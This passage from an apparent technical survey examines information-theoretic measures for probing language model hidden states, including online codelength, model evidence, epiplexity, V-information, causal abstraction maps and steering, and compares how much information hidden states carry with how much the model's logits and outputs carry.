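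They attribute the negative values to overfitting, because a high-dimensional representation with a weak prior leaves the observer too much freedom in fitting the data. An approximation may also have contributed. A Bayesian observer averages over all predictors that are still plausible, but the experiments used only the most probable one, which tends to be more confident than the average.

Pimentel and Cotterell also object to surplus description length. Whitney and colleagues first defined it with ε equal to the lowest possible loss, H(Y|X), and said it was then bounded. For a Bayesian observer, this surplus is the information that the labels provide about the predictor's parameters. If the parameters are continuous, their estimates keep gaining digits of precision as labels are added, so the surplus has no upper limit. For example, when a single unknown probability is estimated from n labels,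 the surplus is roughly ½ log₂ n bits, or about 5 bits for 1,000 labels and 10 bits for a million.

The objection is correct for that first definition, though the growth is slow. It doesn't apply if the tolerance is higher than the loss the probe eventually reaches, because the sum then stops growing. A finite set of predictors is different, as in the secret string example. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so 100 bits are enough to identify the right one, and there is then no more precision to learn.

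### Letting the evidence select the probe

A comparison of two representations with one fixed probe may favour the representation that happens to suit that probe. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, therefore select a probe for each representation separately. They use the model evidence, which is the probability that a type of probe gives to all the labels before any training, averaged over its prior:

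evidence = ∫ p(labels | θ, hidden states) p(θ) dθ

A probe type gives the labels a low probability if it is too simple to fit them well under any setting of θ, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over a vast number of possible labellings.

By the chain rule of probability, minus log₂ of the evidence is the online codelength of an observer who updates the prior after every label. For the secret string, 1,000 labels almost always rule out all but one of the 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely candidates, so the evidence is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the codelength is 100 bits. Immer and colleagues therefore treat description length and evidence as equivalent for probabilistic probes. They add a separate choice of probe for each representation.

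They tested 28 tasks in six languages, choosing between linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers. On tasks about words and grammatical relations, the evidence seldom favoured a linear probe, except for random representations. FastText beat multilingual BERT on tense in all the languages and on every word-level task in Turkish, where word endings carry much of the grammar. BERT was always better on grammatical relations. On two of the English sentence tasks, the evidence always favoured a linear probe. But the evidence was hardly higher than for random vectors, so these probes were probably just predicting the most common label.

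Random representations never came out best. This was an easy test to pass, because the random representation gave each example a fresh random vector, which carries no information. By contrast, the random networks that cause problems in other probing studies preserve their input.

On German parts of speech, weakly regularised linear probes did much better on the training words than on new ones. For English parts of speech, Immer and colleagues gave every weight in a linear probe its own regularisation strength, and maximising the evidence drove many of the weights to zero. The evidence is then no longer a full codelength, because the strengths were set using the labels and Bob would need to know them before he could decode anything. Specifying thousands of strengths may take many bits, whereas specifying one of three architectures takes less than 2.

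### Whether an online code contains a price for the probe

Bob has the trained probe at the end of an online code, even though the code never transmits it. Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the codelength must therefore include a description of the trained network. The natural candidate for the length of that description is Voita and Titov's excess, which is the online codelength minus the final probe's loss on the same labels. The theorem by Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier makes this precise.

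Hold the hidden states fixed and write Y for the whole list of labels. Let p_θ(Y) be the probability that the final probe gives to Y, and p_online(Y) the product of the probabilities used during transmission. The excess is then

L_online − L_final = log₂ [p_θ(Y) / p_online(Y)]

Now imagine repeating the experiment with new labels drawn from their true distribution p(Y). Different labels can lead to the same trained parameters θ, and p(Y|θ) is the probability that the labels were Y given that training ended at θ. The theorem assumes that p_θ(Y) is at least p(Y|θ). Replacing the one with the other, then multiplying and dividing by p(Y), gives

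L_online − L_final ≥ log₂ [p(Y|θ) / p(Y)] + log₂ [p(Y) / p_online(Y)]

By Bayes' rule, p(Y|θ) / p(Y) equals p(θ|Y) / p(θ). The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over labels, is the number of bits needed to describe θ to someone who knows how often training produces each set of parameters. This number excludes any randomness in the training itself, by the bits-back argument. The average of the last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative.

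The secret string satisfies the theorem exactly. If s is random, training on 1,000 labels practically always finds it and leaves no loss. The excess is 100 bits, the description of s takes 100 bits, and the last term is zero. If s was instead fixed before the experiment, the inputs determine every label, so new labels for the same inputs would be identical and training would always produce the same parameters. The description length of θ is then zero, and the last term accounts for all 100 bits of the excess.

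For probes of truth, if the text determines whether each statement is true, the labels cannot vary for given hidden states, so the theorem guarantees zero bits for the probe. The assumption also becomes very strict, because p(Y|θ) is 1 and the probe must predict its training labels with complete certainty. Unless we also treat the rule behind the labels as unknown, the theorem does not support the view that an online codelength includes bits for the probe.

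Yang and colleagues tested their result on image classifiers. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the excess had a correlation of about 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. They left out networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less. Some correlation is expected, because the excess is nearly a generalisation gap by construction. It adds up losses on blocks the network has not yet seen and subtracts the final training loss. On CIFAR-100, three of 99 networks, all severely underfitted, had a negative excess, which can't be an upper bound on any description length. The experiments did not measure the description length of any parameters.

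Memorisation inflates Voita and Titov's excess. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* by subtracting the final predictor's loss on new examples instead. Suppose a coin toss decides the label of each of 1,000 different statements. A probe could memorise all the labels, which would make Voita and Titov's excess about 1,000 bits. If the probe is well calibrated on new statements, encoding 1,000 new coin-toss labels also takes 1,000 bits, so the excess description length is zero. It can be negative if the probe is overconfident. Excess description length is at most the surplus description length with ε set to the lowest achievable loss, and the two are equal when training reaches that loss.

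Donoway and colleagues designed the measure to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability a language model already has or teaches it a new one. If the ability was already there, they expect the model to absorb few bits relative to the improvement. They state that the quantity does not measure knowledge in any philosophical sense. It depends on the training algorithm, and it does not show whether better predictions come from understanding or from a superficial pattern. Nor does a low value show that the model had hidden knowledge, because a model that already displayed its understanding before fine-tuning would also have a low value.

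### Epiplexity and the price of choosing a predictor

An explicit price for the predictor requires a definition that includes one. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced, comes from a two-part code with a time limit. For labels Y and inputs X, both covering a whole dataset, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[−log₂ P(Y|X)]

among all programs that compute their probabilities within time T. Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The conditional epiplexity is the length of P*, and the conditional time-bounded entropy is the remaining log loss. The first is the structure that an observer with limited time can use, and the second is what still looks random to that observer.

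The secret string example shows how the split between epiplexity and entropy depends on the size of the dataset. If s came from coin tosses, no program shorter than about 100 bits can contain it. For 50 labels, sending the labels directly takes 50 bits, which is fewer than storing s would take. The best program therefore ignores the input, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is 50 bits. For 1,000 labels, the best program contains s, so the epiplexity is a little over 100 bits and the entropy is zero.

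Finzi and colleagues note that one can replace the time limit with a restriction to a particular class of functions. If that class is a predictive family V, the definition connects V-information with description length. Write |f| for the number of bits needed to specify a predictor f in V, and loss(f) for its expected log loss per label. For N labels and a representation R, every f in V satisfies

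H_V(Y|R) ≤ (1/N) · min over g in V of [ |g| + N · loss(g) ] ≤ |f|/N + loss(f)

The middle expression is the shortest two-part description per label. The inequality on the left holds because no member of V has a loss below the conditional V-entropy and no description has a negative length. As N grows, |f|/N shrinks to zero for any fixed f, so the description length per label approaches the conditional V-entropy. (With real-valued weights, f stands for a rounded predictor that comes as close to the best loss as one likes.)

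V-information limits which predictors an observer may use but, unlike description length, doesn't count the bits needed to specify the chosen predictor. If V contains the predictors for all 2¹⁰⁰ secret strings, the raw input has 1 bit of V-information about the label, whatever the size of the dataset. The two-part code uses 100 bits to specify the predictor, so it saves nothing until there are more than 100 labels. After that it saves 1 − 100/N bits per label, where N is the number of labels. This is 0.9 bits for 1,000 labels and 0.999 for 100,000.

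Neither quantity includes the effort of finding the predictor, which was Finzi and colleagues' objection to V-information. They prefer a single limit on training and running time combined. Their practical estimates include training time, but the formal definition of epiplexity limits only the finished program's running time. It therefore still allows a program with a built-in decryption key, which would add only a few thousand bits to the program's length. Once there are enough messages to justify storing the key, the encrypted-message problem described for V-information applies to epiplexity too.

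One of Finzi and colleagues' estimates of program length, which they call heuristic, is the area under the loss curve above the final loss. This is essentially Voita and Titov's excess. The estimate subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be an upper bound on anything. Even if it were an upper bound on program length, the program of that length might take too long to run.

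Their more rigorous alternative, requential coding, trains a student network on artificial data sampled from a teacher network. Alice doesn't have to reproduce any particular dataset, so she needs bits only for the difference between the teacher's predictions and the student's at each step. In their comparison, the loss-curve estimate was typically several times as large as the requential one, although the two usually ranked datasets similarly. Likewise, an excess of 140 bits for a probe is useful for comparing representations but should not be taken as the probe's literal size.

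Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity to decide which data are worth training on, where a high value is good. They trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. The position-first data had higher epiplexity, and networks trained on them were later better at judging who was ahead in a game. For a probe, a high value would mean that extracting the label from the hidden state takes a long program, which is evidence against the model having the label readily available. A value near zero is ambiguous because it occurs both when a very short program can read off the label and when no program within the compute limit can predict it. Only the remaining entropy distinguishes these two cases.

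## Choosing the predictive family

Every V-information value depends on the predictive family, and every codelength depends on the type of probe. In the exclusive-or example, a logistic predictor got no usable information about the label from the two input bits, but a predictor that could also use the bits' product got a full bit. An experimenter who picks the family after seeing the results can therefore report very different values for the same hidden states. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) sort the usual ways of choosing a probe into three principles and add a fourth.

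### Four ways to choose a probe

The oldest choice is linear probes. Pimentel and colleagues trace it to Alain and Bengio's view that a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its final layer. This is a strong argument for a language model's last hidden state, since the model computes its logits with a single matrix. It also has some force at earlier layers, because attention heads and feed-forward networks both begin by multiplying the rescaled hidden state by a matrix. The next component can therefore detect a linear pattern in one step, but needs further computation to detect a nonlinear one.

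Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a case in which a linear reading was enough. A small network had learned to decide whether two pairs of objects were of the same kind, meaning that the objects were identical in both pairs or different in both. No group of its neurons corresponded to the intermediate question of whether the first two objects were identical, but some coordinates did after a simple rotation of one layer's vector space. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores such an intermediate variable nonlinearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that do. These networks had learned to repeat sequences of symbols, and they used a vector's direction to store the symbol and its magnitude to store the symbol's position.

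Pimentel and colleagues gave the opposite advice in 2020, which was to use the most powerful probe available. When a linear probe fails, the representation may still hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't read, and only the failure of a stronger probe can make that unlikely. Powerful probes are therefore better for supporting claims of absence, such as the claim that engineers have removed a sensitive attribute from a representation. They are poor evidence for claims about what a model has learned, because a perfect probe would recover the same information from a trained network, an untrained one and the text itself.

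They also have a practical drawback. Pimentel and colleagues split the log loss that a probe reaches on test data into four parts:

test loss = H(Y|R) + loss from the family's limits + loss from imperfect training + sampling error

A larger family can represent the true probabilities better, but it is harder to train. For a family as large as all of BERT, the researchers expect imperfect training to cause more error than the family's limits, so the resulting number would mostly reflect how well the training worked.

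A compromise is to use the simplest probe that performs well, on the grounds that probing should reveal how easy the information is to extract. But simplicity can mean few weights, a short codelength or a small number of labels, and a probe can be simple in one sense but not another. It is also unclear how much accuracy to give up for a simpler probe. Description length and model evidence settle that trade-off by measuring both accuracy and simplicity in bits. However, they measure simplicity for a newly trained classifier, and a pattern that is simple for this classifier may not be simple for the rest of the network.

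The architectural bottleneck principle limits the probe to the architecture of the model component that receives the hidden state, so V contains every function that this component could compute with different weights. The probe is linear if the component is the output layer, and nonlinear with a fixed number of units if it is a feed-forward network. This makes the choice of family much less arbitrary, although the experimenter still has to choose the component.

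### An attention head as a probe

Pimentel and colleagues tried the principle on syntax trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "Dogs chase cats", for example, both "dogs" and "cats" depend on "chase". They imitated an attention head because only attention heads have access to several positions at once. A head multiplies the hidden states by two matrices, K and Q, and gives each pair of words a score:

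score(i, j) = (K hᵢ) · (Q hⱼ)

A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. The probe has exactly this form, but its matrices start from random values and learn from correct syntax trees while the language model stays frozen. It treats the weight w(i, j) as the strength of a link between two words and gives a whole tree the probability

p(tree | hidden states) = (product of w over the tree's links) / (sum of such products over all possible trees)

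A sentence of 15 words, the average length in the English data, has 15¹⁴ possible trees, so identifying one without any other information takes about 55 bits. Adding up one product per tree would be infeasible, but a theorem from graph theory reduces the sum to a determinant.

The probe extracted 28.0 bits per English sentence from the seventh layer of multilingual BERT. Two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, gave 25.5 and 27.7 bits at their best layers. An untrained network with BERT's architecture gave lower values. To estimate the mutual information, the researchers trained 50 versions of a larger neural parser, and the best gave 31.2 bits. They also tested a more constrained probe, similar to those in earlier work, in which K and Q had to be the same matrix, so the score for "dogs" depending on "chase" always equals the score for "chase" depending on "dogs". This probe extracted only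 about 23 bits. The difference of 5 bits comes entirely from the choice of family, since BERT and the sentences were the same.

The attention probe extracted roughly 90% as much information as the larger parser (28.0 of 31.2 bits). This share is approximate because the two figures are reductions in loss from different baselines. For each type of probe, the researchers set the baseline by measuring its loss when it was given the positions of the words but no hidden states.

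### What a component could extract and what it does extract

The 28.0 bits figure is for an attention head that is not part of BERT. Pimentel and colleagues also put the attention weights from BERT's own heads into the same formula and counted how many words the resulting trees linked correctly. No head's weights strongly resembled a syntax tree. The heads might still capture syntax jointly, with each one tracking a few kinds of link.

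The researchers therefore distinguish between what a component could extract and what it does extract. The first is an upper limit on the second, and they leave open how far apart the two are. The limit applies only to a single head, and several heads and later layers together might extract more. It also assumes the best possible head. A trained probe may fall short of that, so the measured value can be lower than the true limit.

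In the invented true/false case, suppose a linear probe on the last hidden state answers 90% of the questions correctly, while the model's own output layer answers 70% correctly. The probe has the form of an output layer, so an output layer with different weights could also reach 90% from that hidden state. The 90% is relevant to the model because the family was chosen to match its architecture, but only an intervention on the hidden states can test whether the model uses the pattern the probe found.

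### Matching networks to algorithms without limits

Interventions also require choosing a family. In causal abstraction, the method described earlier for matching a network to an algorithm, researchers apply a reversible map to the hidden states, swap some of the new coordinates between two inputs, and then reverse the map. They have to decide which maps to allow.

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues that arbitrary maps can match any network to any algorithm rests on five conditions:

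- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs have different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, each output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task on ordinary inputs.

An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table. Each hidden state identifies its input, so for every pair of inputs the map can yield a hidden state that makes the network produce the output the algorithm prescribes.

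Their language-model task was to name the person who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues aligned this algorithm with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, including the two smallest, which never learned the task. The largest began to learn it only at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave near-perfect alignment throughout training. The untrained networks fail the theorem's last condition, so their near-perfect alignment is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't cover.

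An apparent finding can also depend on the choice of map. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps seemed to show where a small network stores the answer to each comparison, because they aligned well with its first two layers and much worse with the third. Nonlinear maps aligned almost perfectly with all three layers.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, unrestricted maps make the result meaningless, and there is no principled point in between. During training, the linear maps followed the largest model's own accuracy more closely than the nonlinear ones did. The researchers therefore leaned towards linear maps, but they could not justify this preference formally, and the linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself. Testing on new material offers some protection. When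 the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, the alignment broke down, as it would if the map were close to a lookup table.

Putnam and Searle raised the same difficulty in philosophy long before language models. They argued that if almost any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, the claim that a system implements a computation becomes trivial. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of admissible mappings, just as V-information is defined relative to V.

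### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting the family to linear maps doesn't rule out errors. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical copy of a language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. But a linear map can combine it with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes "is" to "are", as though the model's choice of verb depended on gender.

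The paper proves that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates two classes of input clearly enough and another direction steers the output. The two directions need not be related in the model's normal operation. The researchers found the false link between gender and verb number in Pythia 1B, a real model without an added neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a coordinate that seemed to hold the carried one in two-digit addition, but deleting the two dimensions that the map relied on reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not rely on those dimensions for addition, because language models sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The maps in both experiments were only slightly more flexible than rotations.

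A linear probe also cannot show whether the model uses the information it extracts. If half the subjects are masculine, the probe could extract one bit about gender from the extra neuron, even though no component reads that neuron. The architectural bottleneck principle would not solve this problem, because the next component could read the neuron if its weights were different.

### Baselines and several families

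No single family suits every purpose, so experimenters need controls that work with any of them. One control is to train the same kind of probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer. A fair baseline has to include all the tokens, for instance by averaging their embeddings, because the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole statement while its embedding may represent only a full stop. A linear probe on this average is a kind of weighted word count, so any success it has requires no computation by the model.

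An untrained network with the same architecture is often a stricter control, because its random layers also combine words. Some of these random combinations may help a linear probe, much as the product ab made exclusive-or linear. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this control for probes that predict the answer to a reasoning problem before the model generates any text. Its method, called V-probing but unrelated to V-information, trains a linear classifier together with a small adjustment to the embeddings. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, as percentages of held-out problems.

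| Task | Always guessing the most common answer | Probe on untrained network | Probe on pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, true/false, hard | 50.0 | 52.2 | 60.3 |
| Logic puzzles, true/false, easy | 50.0 | 51.2 | 80.7 |
| Mathematics, true/false | 50.0 | 53.7 | 64.9 |
| Chains of syllogisms, four choices, hard | 25.0 | 35.3 | 89.1 |
| Chains of syllogisms, four choices, easy | 25.0 | 57.2 | 100.0 |

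Zhang and colleagues state that the probe does no better on a random network than guessing the most common answer. That is roughly true of the true/false tasks, but on the easy syllogisms the probe scores 57%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording of the premises probably reveals part of the answer. A conclusion such as "no A are B" requires a negative premise, so a probe can rule out some answers without following the chain. The pretrained model's hidden states also contain this clue, so the probe's perfect score on them should be compared with 57% rather than 25%, which makes the gain 43 points instead of 75.

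Experimenters can also report results for several families. If a linear probe extracts 0.53 bits about the truth of statements and a probe with a hidden layer extracts 0.55, the choice between them hardly matters. If the linear probe extracts only 0.05 bits and the other still extracts 0.55, any claim that the hidden states contain this information has to specify an observer who can compute nonlinear functions. Pimentel and colleagues mention that some researchers want to avoid picking one probe by considering every probe that offers the best accuracy for its complexity.

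### How many labels a small probe can store

A further defence of probing is that a probe with few parameters cannot have stored many arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this argument for N true/false labels that are independent coin tosses. If the probe's trainable parameters can hold at most P bits, its expected accuracy on these labels is at most

1/2 + √(0.35 · P/N)

The labels have N bits of entropy and can influence the predictions only through the parameters. By the data-processing inequality, the predictions share at most P bits of information with the labels, so at least N − P bits of uncertainty about the labels remain. If a prediction is right with probability a, at most h(a) bits of uncertainty remain about its label, where h(a) is the entropy of a two-way label with probabilities a and 1 − a. Averaging over all labels gives h(accuracy) ≥ 1 − P/N. The formula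 above follows from this and a standard inequality between entropy and probability.

With 20,000 labels, the size of the training sets for the puzzles and syllogisms, a probe that holds 580 bits could reach at most 60% accuracy. But the paper gives no value for P. A two-output classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state of 3,584 numbers has 7,168 weights, or about 115,000 bits at 16 bits each. The formula allows 100% accuracy at about 14,400 bits, so it does not limit this probe's accuracy.

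Counting the different sets of predictions a linear classifier can make gives a tighter bound, because many settings of the weights give the same predictions. On 20,000 fixed hidden states of this size, the classifier can make at most about 2^13,600 different sets of predictions. With P = 13,600, the inequality for h limits the accuracy to about 94%. V-probing also adjusts the embeddings, so its limit is higher.

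The assumption of random labels is a more serious problem. In the secret-string example, 100 bits are enough to label 20,000 inputs correctly, whereas the formula with P = 100 would allow an accuracy of only 54%. The results differ because the theorem is about random labels, and the labels in the example follow a rule. A small probe can therefore learn a compact rule by itself, which is what a sceptic would suspect of a probe for logic or truth. The bound also applies to accuracy on the training labels, while the table reports accuracy on held-out problems, where memorising random labels would not help. The comparison with an untrained network is better evidence because it shows directly how much the probe can achieve without the model's training.

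### Steering and the gap between two readings

The choice of family matters more if it is connected with how models behave. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested for such a connection using steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to change the output. For each kind of question, the steering vector was the average hidden state for prompts with a particular answer minus the average for the other prompts.

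Billa compared two ways of reading the answer from a hidden state. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own final rescaling and output matrix to an earlier layer and checks whether the correct token gets the highest score. The alternative first passes the hidden state through a small trained nonlinear network. The probe gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. On Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the gap was 72 percentage points for geography questions, where the nonlinear reading was always right and the logit lens was right 28% of the time. For the other four kinds of question, the gap was between 14 and 24 points. The nonlinear reading also worked earlier for sequences such as the days of the week, reaching 91% accuracy at layer 5, while the logit lens stayed at zero until layer 18. Steering at the middle layer had almost no effect on any of the five kinds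 of question.

Billa used the accuracy of the logit lens, not the gap itself, to predict whether steering would work. Across 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia, the rank correlation between the best logit-lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both values were close to zero. Among concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 on two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three. One exception was even and odd numbers, for which the logit lens reached 27% accuracy on Gemma but steering changed the probability of the target word by less than one percentage point.

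A trained linear probe was a poor guide to steering. It was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but for sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the target answer by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 points at the best layer for steering. Billa concludes that alignment with the model's own output matrix matters more than whether some linear separator exists. The probe's accuracy may also be less impressive than it sounds, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer. If the probe had to separate these from the rest, as the description suggests, always guessing "other" would have been right 98% of the time. Measuring the probe's saving in bits relative to the label's entropy would have shown this.

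The experiment supports the architectural bottleneck principle for one component, the output layer. The logit lens is a single fixed linear predictor, so its failure shows only that this particular matrix cannot extract the information, which could still be linearly decodable. Part of the correlation also follows from the setup, because steering near the end of the network changes the output through the same matrix that the logit lens uses. The model may still be able to use the information at layer 5, where the logit lens reads zero. Gemma completes 78% of the sequences correctly, so its later layers evidently turn the contents of the early ones into the right token. Attention heads and feed-forward networks read the hidden state at layer 5, so a probe for what they could extract would need a similar architecture.

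## Comparing a hidden state with the model's output on one scale

A probe's lead over the model's answers can come from the hidden state, but also from differences in how the experimenter reads the two. In the invented true/false case, information about a statement's truth passes through a chain:

fact → prompt → hidden state → logits → chosen token

Let Y be the correct label, R the rescaled final hidden state at the last position, L the logits and A the chosen token. The model computes R from the prompt and L from R, and the software picks A from L. None of these steps has access to Y, so the data-processing inequality gives

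I(A;Y) ≤ I(L;Y) ≤ I(R;Y) ≤ I(prompt;Y)

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses the part of this chain from the hidden state to the token, with L restricted to the logits of the candidate answers. The inequalities hold for an observer without computational limits, but for a limited observer usable information can increase at any step, as it did in the exclusive-or example. If a probe on the hidden state outperforms the model's output, the output may therefore have lost information, or the hidden state may only be easier for the probe to read.

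### Three mismatches in the usual comparison

The usual comparison sets the probe's 90% accuracy against the model's 70%, but the experimenter trained only the probe on the question. A fair comparison would use the same labelled statements to train a second probe to predict truth from the model's logits. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, applying the output matrix from one stage of a model's training to the final hidden state from another. If a different matrix gets the right answer from the same state, the state already contained the answer in a form that some version of the model could decode. The experimenter doesn't fit these matrices to the labels, but choosing the most accurate matrix does use the labels.

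The probe also takes thousands of numbers as input, while the experimenter often reduces the model's output to one word, which doesn't show how far apart the logits were.

Finally, the two percentages ignore confidence. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that probes often did better than outputs because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they gave more correct answers with high confidence. Villuri and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing how often a valid conclusion scores higher than an invalid one. This ranking score doesn't depend on the cut-off or the level of confidence, but the difference between two ranking scores is not an amount of information.

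### Two logits that determine the label

Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small example in which the logits determine the label but the model's answer gives no information about it. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the hidden state equals Y. The model can answer "zero", with logit 0, or "one", with logit Y − 2. The logit for "one" is therefore −2 or −1. Both are below 0, so the model always answers "zero" and is wrong whenever Y is 1.

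A probe on the hidden state predicts the label correctly on every one of these errors. The label can also be recovered exactly from the output logits, because the logit for "one" is −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The table shows how many bits per label several ways of reading these two logits save, compared with guessing by coin toss, which takes 1 bit per label.

| Reading of the output | Accuracy | Saving (bits) |
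|---|---|---|
| Chosen word | 50% | 0 |
| Model's own probabilities | 50% | −0.04 |
| Cut-off moved from 0 to −1.5 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Cut-off moved, distances from it multiplied by 10 | 100% | 0.99 |

Moving the cut-off makes every answer correct but leaves the correct answer with a probability of only 0.62. The remaining bits come from raising that probability, which doesn't change the accuracy.

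A probe's accuracy on the model's errors is also weak evidence because, with two possible answers, the correct label on an error is always the opposite of the model's answer. In this example, a probe that always answered "one", whatever its input, would also be right on all the errors. It would be wrong on all the other examples, so an experimenter has to report its accuracy on those too.

Ravulapalli and Chadha propose a test that avoids these problems. They train one probe on the final hidden state and another on the candidate logits from the same trials, then compare the probes' log losses on a prompt template that neither was trained on. If the logits keep all the information about the label that is in the hidden state, the best possible predictors from each have the same log loss. The test detected no advantage for the hidden state on the errors of a fully trained Pythia model with 1.4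 billion parameters.

### A frozen output is one predictor

A predictive family includes the option of ignoring the input, but the model's own probabilities come from a single fixed predictor without that option. The saving from these probabilities can therefore be negative, as it is in the table above and was for the overconfident output in the invented case.

Recalibration embeds the output in a family. Let d be the logit for "true" minus the logit for "false", and let V contain every predictor of the form

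p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·d + b))

With a = 1 and b = 0, this is the model's own output, restricted to the two answers. With a = 0, it is a fixed guess. The observer can therefore ignore the input, so the best member of V never saves less than 0 bits. In the overconfident case, d is always 2.94 or −2.94. Setting a to 0.29 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.7 and raises the saving from −0.348 to 0.119 bits.

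The family needs both parameters, because an offset b alone can't lower the confidence of "true" and "false" verdicts at the same time, and a multiplier a alone can't move the cut-off in the example with two logits.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) defines calibration error as how much the best possible post-processing would reduce a predictor's loss, and refinement error as the loss that remains. If the post-processing can be any function of the score, the refinement error in log loss is H(Y|score). This is lower than H(Y), the loss from always predicting the label's base rate, by exactly the mutual information between the score and the label. If recalibration can adjust only a and b, the reduction from H(Y) is at most that much.

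Recalibration sometimes needs no labelled examples. Villuri and colleagues placed the cut-off at the median logit difference, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, and got 81% accuracy, the same as with a fitted cut-off. But a cut-off fitted for one wording of the prompt worked less well for others, so each wording needs its own.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* builds a family around a fixed output layer in another way, by adding trainable maps that feed a different hidden state into that layer. The score can't be negative, because the observer may use whichever hidden state gives the lower loss. The comparison is still not matched, because only one of the two hidden states reaches the output layer through a trained map.

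### Reading all the logits of the final layer

An experimenter can also read all the logits instead of two. For the final layer, algebra then settles the comparison for linear probes. Let h be the rescaled final hidden state, a vector of D numbers, and let W be the output matrix, which has D columns and one row per vocabulary token. The logits are

z = W h

Suppose W has full column rank, which means that every change in h changes at least one logit. The matrix WᵀW then has an inverse, and

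h = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ z

The hidden state is therefore a linear function of the logits. A linear probe on the hidden state computes a score w·h + b, and substituting for h gives

w·h + b = [W (WᵀW)⁻¹ w] · z + b

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the logits, with its weights in square brackets. Every linear probe on h has such a counterpart with identical predictions, so the best linear probe on h can't beat the best one on all the logits. The best linear probe on the logits can't beat the best one on h either, because a probe u·z + b on the logits equals (Wᵀu)·h + b. The V-information for linear probes is therefore the same for h and the logits. The same argument applies to neural-network probes that begin by multiplying their input by an unrestricted trainable matrix.

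The logits are highly redundant, which is why so few directions have to be recovered. They always lie in a subspace of at most D dimensions, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024).

Commercial services usually return the logarithms of probabilities instead of logits. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show that these can be enough. The softmax divides every token's term by the same sum, which cancels when one compares two tokens:

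ln p(i) − ln p(j) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

where wᵢ is the row of W for token i. With j fixed, D such differences determine h, provided that the vectors wᵢ − wⱼ are linearly independent. Nazir and colleagues used 100 extra tokens in practice because some rows of W are almost dependent. They put the number of log-probabilities needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo at around 4,600, out of a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. Probabilities can lose one direction that the logits preserve, since a change that raises all the logits equally has no effect on them.

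The equality holds for the best possible probes, but trained probes may differ. If a direction in h hardly changes any logit, a probe on the logits needs very large weights to detect it, and rounding or a penalty on large weights may make detection impossible. The equality also takes h to be the state after rescaling. Rescaling removes the vector's overall length, so a probe on the state before rescaling might use information that is missing from both h and the logits.

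### Fewer logits, earlier layers and sampled text

The algebra doesn't apply to a few candidate logits. Two logits are two weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, and a linear probe on the state can use directions that affect neither. A probe that recovers more information than two logits provide may not recover more than the whole output provides. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models yes-or-no questions about images and could hardly recover an object's colour from the "yes" and "no" logits. In two of three models, however, 30 to 40 logits were almost as informative about colour as the best hidden state.

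Earlier layers are different because the computation between them and the logits is nonlinear. A linear probe on a middle layer can therefore predict a label better than a linear probe on all the logits. If the final hidden state identifies the prompt, as the injectivity theorem implies, the earlier state can't have more mutual information with the label, so the better prediction only means that the label is easier to extract with a linear probe there. The earlier state may even have less mutual information, since later attention layers can bring in relevant information from other positions.

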